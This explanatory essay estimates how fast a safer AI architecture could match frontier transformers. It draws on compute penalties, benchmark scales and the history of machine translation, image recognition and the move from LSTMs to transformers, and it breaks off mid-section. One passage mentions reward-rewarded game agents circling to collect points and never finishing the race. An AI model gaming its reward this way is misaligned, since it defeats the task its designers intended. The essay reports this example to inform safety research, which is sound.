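# How long a safer AI architecture would need to catch up with the frontier

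## What catching up means and how it is measured

Nearly all of the most capable AI systems of the mid-2020s are very large neural networks of a type called transformers. Nobody can yet fully explain how such a network arrives at its output, so some researchers would rather build AI on designs that people can inspect more easily, or that come with a mathematical argument that the system will not act harmfully of its own accord. The practical question is how many years such a design would need to match or replace the leading systems if it worked in the laboratory today.

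A design can lose all its value by arriving late. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it about as early. How much the date matters depends on the world the system enters. In one of his scenarios, a single AI system improves so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage. A project whose system takes 100 days longer to build loses, even if that system is twice as capable at half the price. In another scenario, AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and arriving late does little harm.

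### Networks, compute and benchmarks

A neural network is a program made up of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the sum. A model at the frontier (the most capable general systems at a given date) can have hundreds of billions of these weights, also called parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them in tiny steps to improve the output by some chosen measure, the training objective. For a language model, the objective is usually to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text written by people.

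The architecture of such a network is how its parts are arranged and how information flows between them. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is one example. Its distinctive part is attention, a step in which the computation for each token draws directly on all the earlier tokens. Other layers then process each token separately. Attention takes more computation for each new token as the text before it gets longer.

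Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers use it first for pretraining, a long stage of training on general text, and then for post-training, which refines the model through chosen examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to a reward. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If the tasks are four-option questions, random guessing scores 25 per cent on average.

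### Three depths of change

How long a new design takes depends a great deal on how much of the present recipe its makers throw away.

The shallowest change keeps the network and gives it a new training objective, as in diffusion language models. Most of these are transformers, but they fill in missing words in flexible order instead of always predicting the next one. A network that predicts text well already contains much of what this task requires, so developers can start from trained weights. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) describes a diffusion model that started from a pretrained transformer with an adapted attention step. It passed a set level of accuracy in predicting text after about 8,000 training steps, while a comparison model that started from random weights took about 350,000. The effects of post-training can also carry over. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training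 Weights* (2026) describes taking the change that post-training made to an ordinary model's weights and adding it to a diffusion model. This worked nearly as well as post-training the diffusion model directly.

A change of architecture is more extensive, since some of the old parts have no place in the new network, but much can still be reused. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) took finished transformers and replaced every attention layer with a recurrent layer, which carries a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back over the whole text. They copied the weights that had a counterpart in the new network, trained the new layers to imitate the outputs of the old ones, then trained the whole model to reproduce the original's predictions. The largest conversion, with 72 billion parameters, cost under $2,000. The method used less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens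 that leading transformers need in pretraining.

The converted models were good but imperfect copies. The best 7-billion-parameter conversion kept 92 per cent of its original's margin over guessing on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But the converted models were weaker on complex tasks with long texts, and a converted reasoning model gained less than its original from being allowed to reason for longer. Claims of a perfect match deserve some suspicion. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports that another conversion, Llamba, matched its originals with 0.1 per cent of their training compute, while Goldstein and colleagues list Llamba's 8-billion-parameter version at 84 per cent of the original's margin on MMLU.

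Conversion also depends on copying a model that somebody has already trained in the standard way, so a design that relies on it can only follow the frontier. The copying is itself a problem for a safer design, because a network trained to reproduce another network's predictions is likely to reproduce its faults as well.

The deepest change replaces a period's whole paradigm, meaning its architecture, objective, data, hardware and working methods, as the move from hand-written rules to neural networks did. World models, which learn how scenes unfold from video and other sensory data, change only part of the paradigm, since they keep neural networks but need different data. In the newsletter Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), Oliver Cameron, head of the world-model company Odyssey, called today's general-purpose versions "sort of GPT-2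 equivalents", which would put them level with a language model of 2019. The videos they need are so much scarcer than text that start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

Computers and money carry over even to a new paradigm. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) rests much of its case on this. It argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that because the industry has now scaled up, a company willing to commit to a new paradigm could give it enormous compute almost at once. The argument is sound for chips, provided the new paradigm runs well on them. But compute does not supply missing data or the experience that engineers gain only by training large models of the new kind. The essay also grants that frontier companies will not risk a new paradigm while the present one keeps improving,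 which is the situation a safer design would face.

A shallow change can also save less than it seems to. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates how probable statements about the world are. The proposal changes the training objective and the preparation of the data but prescribes no new network architecture. However, it forbids any training that rewards the system for the consequences of its outputs, which excludes at least some of the reinforcement learning that frontier developers now rely on heavily. Part of the safety argument also assumes that training starts from random weights, among which dangerous predictors should be very rare. Starting from the weights of an ordinary chatbot, whose behavior the designers wanted to avoid, would save a great deal of compute but put that premise in doubt.

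### The compute penalty

For a design that has to be trained from scratch, the compute penalty measures how far behind it is. The penalty is the training compute the new design needs to reach a certain score, divided by the compute the standard design needs to reach the same score. If the standard design needs 100 units and the new design needs 1,000, the penalty is 10. A penalty below 1 would mean that the new design is more efficient.

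The idea is closely related to the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) devised in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare improvements as different as a web browser and a better prompt. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, with and without the improvement, and then estimate the compute C′ that the plain model would have needed to match the improved one. The gain is C′ divided by C, so it is 5 if the plain model would have needed five times the compute.

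*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces this single number with a function, f(C), defined so that a new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The penalty is then 1/f(C), so a "gain" of 0.1 is a penalty of 10. The penalty can grow with the size of the training run, so a figure from a small experiment may not hold at the frontier.

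Any single figure also depends on the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that post-training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its instruction following more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but did not help on many other language benchmarks. A safer design might likewise have a penalty of 2 on factual questions and 200 on long programming tasks, and an average of the two would be misleading.

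A fair comparison also requires tuning both designs as well as possible, including their learning rates and the balance between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers took many years to find the best way to scale transformers, and that another architecture might require similar effort. The measured penalty for a new design is therefore probably too high. However, researchers who compare their design with an outdated transformer will report a penalty that is too low, because the relevant baseline is the recipe that frontier developers use now.

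The penalty doesn't include the compute needed to run a model. A recurrent network uses the same amount of compute for each new token however long the text is, so it could need more compute than a transformer to train but less to run. Converting the penalty into years requires further assumptions about how fast compute and efficiency grow.

### Four milestones

People who disagree about how fast technologies catch up are often timing different events. Four milestones help to distinguish their claims. The dates in the table are for a hypothetical design.

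| Milestone | What has to happen | Invented date |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | A working model shows that the design functions | Year 0 |
| First win | The design beats the incumbent on one recognised test | Year 3 |
| Broad parity | The design equals the frontier on the same broad set of tasks at the same date | Year 9 |
| Majority use | Most systems in the field use the design | Year 13 |

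Unless another start or end is stated, catch-up time runs from a design's first demonstration to broad parity with the incumbent. By that measure, this design took nine years. Other start and end points give different figures. The design took three years from first demonstration to overtaking the incumbent on a recognised test, six from that first win to broad parity, and thirteen from first demonstration to majority use.

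Real starting dates are less clear than a single "Year 0". Astral Codex Ten dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered neural network, to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010, a gap of 43 years. The transformer could build on existing deep learning research and took five years to reach its first major commercial success, so the age of an idea is a poor guide to how long its next version will take.

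A first win on a benchmark is easy to verify but can easily be overrated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models all come close to full marks and the test no longer separates them. Developers also specialise. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better on a programming benchmark than their general level would predict, while several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

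Judging broad parity thus requires many benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues built such a scale from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They give each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores together, which lets researchers compare two models that never took the same test. Gaps on the scale translate into time. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, so a model 0.2 units below it is 0.2/0.55 of a year behind, or a little over four months.

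The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The lag was longer in some fields, at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026). Developers of open-weight models largely follow the leaders' methods, so their lag is a baseline for catching up without a change of paradigm. It would be harsh to hold a new architecture to a higher standard, and one that stayed within about half a year of the frontier would have reached parity for most practical purposes.

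The frontier keeps advancing while a challenger tries to catch up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. A challenger that improved at the frontier's earlier pace would have fallen further behind since then.

### What "safer" can mean

None of these measures touches on safety, and the word covers several properties that need not come together.

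One way an architecture could be safer is by having internals that people can read. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote the answers into a program as hundreds of if-then rules. *Transformer* recounts that people could follow how such systems reached their decisions, but the systems broke easily and lacked any expertise that doctors could not put into words.

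Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, there is an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data about equally well, multiplied by the factor by which training might increase that share. The researchers argue that both quantities are small but do not prove it. The result does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

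The system in the same proposal is also meant to have no goals of its own. The predictor may forecast the effects of its answers, but nothing in its training favours one outcome over another. Having no goals is separate from being readable, since such a predictor could still be a network that nobody can read. A program could also pursue a harmful goal even if people could read all of it.

Moving away from the transformer can make AI less safe. Adam Marblestone, head of the research organisation Convergent Research, suggested to the publication Transformer that language models pick up roughly normal human values from their training text. Systems that learn only from rewards lack this source of values. In an early OpenAI experiment, software agents rewarded for points in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect them and never finished the race.

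Past changes of technology can help estimate how quickly a safer architecture would catch up, but not how safe it would be. They may also lead to an overestimate of the speed. Engineers usually adopted a new design because it did the job better or more cheaply, and a design whose main merit is safety may offer its first users neither advantage.

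## Machine translation from rules to statistics to neural networks

Machine translation has changed its paradigm twice, from rules to statistics and then to neural networks. Statistical methods took 19 years to get from their first publication to full use in Google Translate. Neural networks took just over two years to get from their first win over a statistical system to the same service. Because the task was the same both times, these speeds are easier to compare than those of changes in different fields. But much of the contrast comes from measuring the two periods from different milestones.

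### Translating by rule

Commercial translation programs of the 1980s, such as the well-known Systran, ran on dictionaries and grammar rules that people had written. To translate *Le chien a mangé mes devoirs* ("The dog ate my homework"), such a program looks up each word and reduces it to its basic form, so that *mangé* becomes the verb *manger*, "to eat". It then uses French grammar rules to work out which words belong together. Here *a*, a form of "to have", combines with *mangé* to make a past tense. Next, the program replaces French words and structures with English ones. *Devoirs* can mean "homework" or "duties", so the program needs a hand-written rule to choose between them. Finally, it uses English grammar rules to put "eat" in the past tense, giving "ate".

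In a rule-based system, an engineer can trace a mistake to a rule and change the rule, though this may break the translations of other sentences. The main drawback is the labour. Linguists have to define the vocabularies and grammars by hand, as Och (2006) pointed out in *Statistical machine translation live*, Google's announcement of its statistical alternative.

### Translating by probability

A group at IBM began work on a different method in 1987. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that he and his colleagues took the mathematics almost unchanged from their research on speech recognition. They pretended that the writer of a French sentence f had first thought of an English sentence e, which a noisy channel then garbled into French. To translate f is to find the most probable original:

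ê = argmaxₑ Pr(e | f) = argmaxₑ Pr(f | e) × Pr(e)

The second step uses Bayes' theorem and drops the denominator, Pr(f), because it is the same for every candidate e. Pr(e) is the language model, which gives high probability to strings of words that look like good English. Pr(f | e) is the translation model, which gives high probability to French words that are likely translations of the English ones.

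Suppose, using invented numbers, that the translation model gives *devoirs* a probability of 0.5 as a translation of "duties" and 0.4 as a translation of "homework". On that basis alone, the program would write "The dog ate my duties". But if "homework" is 100 times as likely as "duties" to follow "ate my", multiplying the two models' probabilities favours "homework" by 100 × 0.4/0.5, or 80 to 1, so the program chooses it without anyone having to write a rule about *devoirs*.

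*The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) describes how the language model in IBM's French-to-English system estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it, by counting three-word sequences in its training text. Even a very large collection of text contains only a fraction of the possible three-word sequences. Of the 75 million different ones in Candide's training text, 54 million occurred only once. The researchers therefore blended these counts with counts of word pairs and single words.

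The translation model was harder to build, because nobody had marked which French words came from which English words. A set of these links is called an alignment. In the example, "ate" links to both *a* and *mangé*. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) gave every English word one set of probabilities for which French words it might produce and another for how many. Further probabilities covered changes in word order.

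To estimate these numbers, the program started by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It then calculated the probability of each possible alignment of a sentence pair, used those probabilities as weights to re-estimate the word translation probabilities, and repeated both steps. If "dog" and *chien* keep appearing in the same sentence pairs, the estimated probability that *chien* translates "dog" rises with each round.

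The training text came from the Canadian parliament, which by law keeps its proceedings in both English and French. By counting alone, across 40,000 sentence pairs, the program found that "not" usually produces two French words, most often *ne* and *pas*. It gave *bravo* a probability of 0.992 as the translation of "hear", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!" It also estimated that "hear" produces one French word with probability 0.416 and none with probability 0.584. Leaving word order aside, the probability that "hear, hear" produces a single *bravo*, the right translation, is therefore 2 × 0.416 × 0.584 × 0.992, or about 0.48, compared with 0.34 for no French word and 0.17 for two *bravos*.

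Whole sentences were much harder. In a test with a vocabulary of only 1,000 English words, the program translated 73 new French sentences. Brown and colleagues judged 48 per cent of the translations reasonable and 37 per cent ungrammatical.

### Candide against Systran

ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded Candide and tested it against commercial programs. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) describes the 1993 round, in which eleven native speakers of English scored translations of 22 French news and business articles. They rated how well formed each sentence was (fluency) and how much of the meaning of an expert's translation it preserved (adequacy), and they answered questions about the content (comprehension). All scores run from 0 to 1.

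| Measure | Year | Candide | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1992 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Fluency | 1993 | 0.580 | 0.540 |
| Adequacy | 1992 | 0.575 | 0.686 |
| Adequacy | 1993 | 0.670 | 0.743 |
| Comprehension | 1993 | 0.729 | 0.813 |

Candide produced better English but lost more of the meaning. It was at a disadvantage because IBM had trained it mostly on parliamentary debates, while the tests used news. Berger and colleagues reported that, on 100 short sentences from parliament, its correct translations rose from 45 in 1992 to 62 in 1993.

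Systran also improved between the two rounds, gaining slightly more than Candide in fluency but less in adequacy, where its lead shrank from 0.111 to 0.073. At that rate, Candide would have caught up in adequacy in about two years. In January 1994, ARPA used a different scoring formula and invited many more commercial programs. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports that Candide beat Systran on comprehension, by 0.781 to 0.684, but that another commercial program, XLT, scored highest on all three measures. Statistical translation had its first win within five years of its first publication and was competitive with much of the market soon after, but it did not displace Systran at Google until 2007.

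### Why statistics took until 2007

Hostility from other researchers best explains the early years. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested a statistical approach in 1949, but most linguists had long since dismissed it. In March 1988, an anonymous reviewer for COLING, the main computational linguistics conference, told the IBM group that "the crude force of computers is not science", though that year's proceedings did include a paper by the group. Somers (1990) admits joining the attack when IBM presented its work at another meeting, even though the early results were not much worse than those of orthodox systems.

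This hostility faded quickly. *Statistical Methods Gaining Ground* (Whitecomb, 1992) reports that by June 1992, supporters of data-driven methods dominated a Montreal conference that had been a stronghold of the rule-based camp. At the conference, IBM's Robert Mercer predicted that rule-based methods would be "on the scrapheap" in five years. Google did not drop them until fifteen years after the conference, so most of the delay came after researchers had changed their minds.

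Statistical translation needs large numbers of sentences paired with their translations, and these were scarce. In 1992 IBM and Bell Labs were still relying on the Canadian parliamentary debates they had used five years earlier. Wilks noted in *Stone Soup and the French Room* (1994) that Systran already handled the few languages with such collections fairly well. The web eventually solved much of this problem. Google's engineers searched it for translated documents and found more in the books the company was scanning, according to Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011).

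Computing power was also short. Wilks reported that Candide needed about an hour to translate a ten-word sentence, and argued that pure statistics would soon reach a ceiling because counting sequences longer than three words was impractical. He also pointed out, correctly, that IBM had begun adding linguistic knowledge, such as tables of word forms, to its supposedly pure system. But the ceiling he predicted depended on the hardware of the day. In 2007 Google's engineers described a language model that used five-word sequences and was trained on up to two trillion words of text.

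Brown and colleagues knew that their model could not treat a group of words as a unit, so the two words "to go" could not together produce *aller*. Researchers developed good ways to translate whole phrases only around 2002 and 2003. Mercer and Peter Brown had left IBM in 1993 for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies.

Progress also depended on a cheap way to measure it. The ARPA evaluation of 1993 required over 12,500 human judgments, far too many for a team that wants to test a new idea every day. In 2002 other IBM researchers published BLEU, a score that a computer can calculate in seconds by comparing a translation with one made by a person:

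BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the computer's translation that also occur in the human one. p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. B is 1 unless the translation is too short, when it lowers the score. If the human translation is "the dog ate my homework" and the computer writes "the dog ate my duties", the shares are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. Their product is 0.2 and its fourth root is 0.67, which researchers usually write as 67.

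BLEU is a crude measure of translation quality. "It was the dog that ate my homework" would score zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the human version. Pooling the counts over thousands of sentences reduces this problem, but the score is still biased towards systems that imitate the wording of human translations. Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues found in 2006 that BLEU scored Systran well below a statistical system, even though human judges rated the statistical system no better. A measure that favours the new approach can speed up a change of paradigm and also make the change look further along than it is.

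Google had offered translation since 2001 using commercial software. In 2003, a few of its engineers set out to improve the service and recruited Franz Och, who was working on statistical translation. Och recalls in Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012) that the company's own system did well in an evaluation run by NIST, the US standards agency, but took 1,000 machines 40 hours to translate 1,000 sentences. That is 40 machine-hours per sentence, far more than Candide had needed. Google had the money to make the system faster once the quality justified the effort, and a year later it could translate a sentence in less than a second.

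Google introduced its system for Chinese and then Arabic in early 2006, and by October 2007 the system had replaced Systran completely, according to Xconomy. Others were slower to switch. *Microsoft Launches Translation Service* (2007) reports that the service Microsoft launched in September 2007 still used Systran for most texts.

### Neural networks in two years

Neural translation had a long prehistory too. In 1997 two Spanish groups trained recurrent networks to translate sentences with methods close to those that later succeeded, but only on toy problems with tiny vocabularies. In the 2000s, researchers began using neural networks as parts of statistical systems. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) notes that the networks were often used to re-rank candidate translations. A network could be useful in this role long before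 it could translate on its own.

In September 2014, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le achieved the first large-scale success with a purely neural system, which translated news from English into French (*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, 2014). One recurrent network read the English sentence and compressed it into 8,000 numbers. A second network wrote the French sentence from those numbers, one word at a time. Training adjusted both networks together to make the correct translation more probable. The system had no separate language model, no alignment and no table of phrases.

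The system scored 34.8 on BLEU, against 33.3 for a phrase-based statistical system. But the 34.8 came from five networks working together, and a single network scored only 30.6. The statistical system was a public baseline, and the best statistical system on the same test scored 37.0. The networks came closest to that record, at 36.5, when the researchers used them to re-rank the baseline's candidate translations. Some of the design was also improvised. Reversing the order of the English input words raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6, and the researchers could only partly explain why.

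Other early neural systems translated long sentences poorly. Researchers at the University of Montreal addressed this by letting the network use every word of the source sentence as it produced the translation. This raised their single network's score on the same English-to-French test from 17.8 to 26.8, according to the lecture slides *Attention & Transformers*. The method was an early form of attention, which the transformer later relied on when it was first demonstrated, also on translation, in 2017.

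The field had an annual contest, WMT, in which human judges compared systems from many groups. In 2015, a neural system from Montreal was among the best from English into German. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) describes the neural systems that Edinburgh entered in eight translation directions the next year. In seven of them, the judges placed Edinburgh first or joint first among the systems that used only the contest's own training data. Part of the gain came from splitting rare words into smaller pieces. The team also used a network to translate ordinary text back into the source language, which created more sentence pairs for training and eased the old shortage of parallel text. A reasonable date for broad parity is therefore August 2016, when the conference took place.

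Earlier neural translation systems were too slow and inaccurate for a public service, according to Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (2016). Google's engineers cut training to about a week by spreading it over many processors, and stored the network's numbers at lower precision to make it run faster. They also split rare words into pieces. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that, on several popular language pairs, human raters found about 60 per cent fewer errors in the neural system's translations than in those of the phrase-based system it was to replace. In November 2016 Google switched to neural translation between English and eight other languages, according to Zeman's *Google Translate Taps Into Neural Machine Translation* (2016).

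This change was fast largely because the statistical period had already supplied what the networks needed. Sutskever and colleagues trained on 12 million sentence pairs from a public collection and measured their progress with BLEU. They also had a list of 1,000 candidate translations per sentence from the baseline system. Google already had a translation service with hundreds of millions of users. Computers had also become powerful enough. Training took about ten days on eight graphics processors, roughly as long as IBM had needed to train Candide's translation model on fifteen workstations, but the network had 384 million parameters and learned the whole task at once.

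Neural translation also met less resistance. Supporters of statistical translation had won their argument against rule-based systems by pointing to test scores, so they had little basis for objecting when neural systems scored higher.

The contrast between the two changes almost disappears if neural translation is counted from the toy systems of 1997. It then took 19 years to reach Google's service, as long as statistical translation took from 1988. The two still differ in how much of that time came before the first serious win. A new AI design that can use existing data, tests and chips starts roughly where neural translation was in 2014. One that needs a new kind of training data is closer to IBM's position in 1988, and a good first result would be little help in predicting how many years remained.

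Both changes also made translation systems harder to inspect. An engineer could read Systran's rules and could still look up what IBM's model had learned about the word "hear", but the 8,000 numbers in the middle of the 2014 system had no meaning that an engineer could look up in this way. Wilks had warned that users of a statistical system could not ask why it had chosen a translation, and wondered how much this would matter. It seems to have mattered very little, since Google twice accepted a less readable system to get better translations.

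### Image recognition, 1989 to 2014

Computer vision waited longer, and then changed even more abruptly. A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns, such as edges, at every position in an image, so it has far fewer weights to learn. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one to recognise handwritten digits from US postcodes. It misread 5 per cent of the test images after training on about 7,300 examples. Banks used its successors to read cheques in the 1990s, but most researchers preferred to design visual features by hand for photographs of ordinary objects.

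ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, made possible a much harder test, an annual contest in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. An answer counted as wrong if the program's five best guesses did not include the correct category. The winning error rate was 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network with 60 million weights, trained for about a week on two graphics cards. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, and the next best entry's was 26.2 per cent. Most entrants used convolutional networks in 2013 and almost all did in 2014, when the winning error rate fell to 6.7 per cent.

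| Milestone | Statistical translation | Neural translation | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 1988 | 1997 on toy tasks, 2014 at full scale | 1989 |
| First win | 1992, on fluency | September 2014 | 1990s on digits, 2012 on photographs |
| Broad parity | About 2005 | August 2016 | 2012 |
| Wide use | October 2007 at Google | From November 2016 at Google | 2013 to 2014 in the ImageNet contest |

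The date when statistical translation reached parity is the least certain, because it is based on how well Google's system did in the NIST evaluation shortly before the system launched.

Convolutional networks were 23 years old before there were enough labelled images and fast enough chips for them to succeed, and they then became the dominant method in about two years. A forecaster in 2011 could have known that the idea was 22 years old and was not winning contests on photographs, but neither fact would have shown how close the change was. The age of a neglected design is therefore weak evidence against it. It is also weak evidence in its favour, because these three designs are famous because they succeeded, and nobody keeps a similar list of ideas from 1989 that have yet to succeed.

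## From recurrent networks to transformers

Eight Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, only seven months after Google Translate began running on recurrent networks. The new design displaced recurrent networks in most language research within about two years. This switch is probably the closest precedent for a move to a safer architecture, since the data, tests and chips stayed much the same while the architecture changed. Researchers have since measured how much extra compute recurrent networks need to match transformers, and how fast that amount grows with the size of the training run.

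### How a recurrent network reads

The standard recurrent network of the time was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from 1997. It reads a text one token at a time and carries two lists of numbers forward: the cell state c, which works as a memory, and the hidden state h, which is its output so far. At token number t it updates both:

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

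Here g_t is new information computed from the current token and the previous hidden state. The network also computes three gates from the same inputs, with values between 0 and 1. The forget gate f_t controls how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate i_t controls how much new information is added to it, and the output gate o_t controls how much of the memory reaches the output. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1.

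Suppose the network is reading "The dog ate my homework because it was hungry". To interpret "it", the network needs information about the dog. Four words have updated the memory since "dog", and if the forget gate was 0.9 each time, 66 per cent of the original signal is left. After 100 words, 0.003 per cent would be left. The network can learn to keep the gate close to 1 for information worth remembering, but its memory has a fixed size and must hold everything else too.

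A separate problem is that the network cannot compute h_100 until it has computed h_99, and so on back to the first word. A chip that can do thousands of multiplications at once therefore sits partly idle.

### How attention replaces the memory

The Montreal group's translation system added attention to a recurrent network. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues dropped the recurrent network and kept the attention.

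A transformer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value, by multiplying the token's numbers by three learned matrices. To update the token "it", the network multiplies the query of "it" by each token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for that token. It divides the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key, to keep them from growing too large. A function called softmax turns the scaled scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of all the values.

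If "dog" scored 2 and "homework" scored 0, and there were no other words, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. The new numbers for "it" would then come mostly from "dog", however many words lay between them. With the queries, keys and values of the whole text stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The 2017 model did this eight times in parallel in each attention layer, with different matrices each time. It also added a code for each token's position, because a weighted average doesn't depend on word order. Vaswani and colleagues noticed that many of these parallel calculations seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence, and suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, which now looks optimistic.

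The formula suits graphics processors because it consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. During training the whole text is known, so the network can process every position at once, with a mask that hides later words when the task is to predict them. The number of sequential steps does not depend on the text's length, whereas a recurrent layer needs one step per token.

Attention also takes less arithmetic than recurrence for sentence-length text. With n tokens and d numbers per token, an attention layer needs on the order of n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d². If n is 50 and d is 512, attention needs about a tenth as many operations. Recurrence needs fewer once n exceeds d, which is one reason newer recurrent designs are attractive for long texts. A transformer also still generates text one token at a time, so its parallelism helps mainly in training.

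### The results of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues tested two sizes of transformer on a standard set of English-to-German translations. They compared the transformers mainly with GNMT, Google Translate's recurrent system, but also with ConvS2S, a convolutional system, and with ensembles, which are several networks working together.

| System | BLEU, English to German | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
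| GNMT, single network | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The big model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and beat the best earlier system by 2 points, using less than a third as much compute. The base model, which trained for 12 hours, is more informative about the compute penalty. It scored higher than a single GNMT network that used seven times as much compute, so GNMT's penalty on this test was more than 7. It also beat the GNMT ensemble, which used 55 times as much, but ensembles use compute inefficiently, so 55 probably overstates the penalty.

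The results for English-to-French translation were less one-sided. The big transformer set a record BLEU score of 41.8, narrowly beating a system that scored 41.3 and took about 50 times as much compute to train, but the base model scored 38.1, below GNMT's 39.9.

### From a translation record to ChatGPT

*The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) describes an experiment from April of that year that applied the newer modelling and training techniques to a recurrent network. That network beat the original transformer on both of the 2017 tests, and hybrids of the two designs did better still. So part of the transformer's early lead came from methods that also worked on recurrent networks.

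Transformers' lead became much harder to dispute when researchers trained them on general text. In June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced OpenAI's first GPT model in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in over 7,000 unpublished books, then adapted it to 12 language tests and set records on nine. They chose a transformer because LSTMs in similar earlier work could use only a short stretch of text. A recurrent network still scored higher on one of the smaller tests, with 61.7 per cent against 56. Google's BERT, another transformer trained on a large body of text, followed in October 2018.

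By October 2019, an industry suite for comparing training hardware included only one recurrent network, GNMT. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) explains that GNMT was included to represent recurrent networks as a group, even though it was less accurate than the transformer on the same data.

Google Translate took longer to switch. In *Recent Advances in Google Translate*, Caswell and Liang (2020) announced in June 2020 that Google had replaced GNMT with a hybrid, in which a transformer read the source sentence but a recurrent network still wrote the translation. The engineers had found that most of the transformer's gain in quality came from using it to read the source, and that a recurrent network was much faster at writing the translation.

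| Date | Event | Time since the transformer paper |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | First demonstration and first win, in translation | – |
| June 2018 | GPT | 1 year |
| October 2018 | BERT | 1 year 4 months |
| June 2020 | Hybrid replaces GNMT in Google Translate | 3 years |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | 5 years 5 months |

Broad parity is best dated to 2018, which gives a catch-up time of a little over a year. That is extremely fast, but the transformer won on its first serious test. Even Google, which had invented the transformer, took three years to replace a working product with the new design, a year longer than it had taken to replace statistical translation with neural networks.

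### The penalty, measured in hindsight

The systems in the table of 2017 results differed in many ways besides architecture. Gundlach and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in the study whose definition of efficiency gains underlies the compute penalty. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar sizes, on the same web text, tokenized the same way. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes and used the results to set the learning rate for every run.

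They compared the networks by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss of 5.3 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 0.5 per cent on geometric average, and 4.4 means about 1.2 per cent. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The researchers estimated that the lowest possible loss is 1.9.

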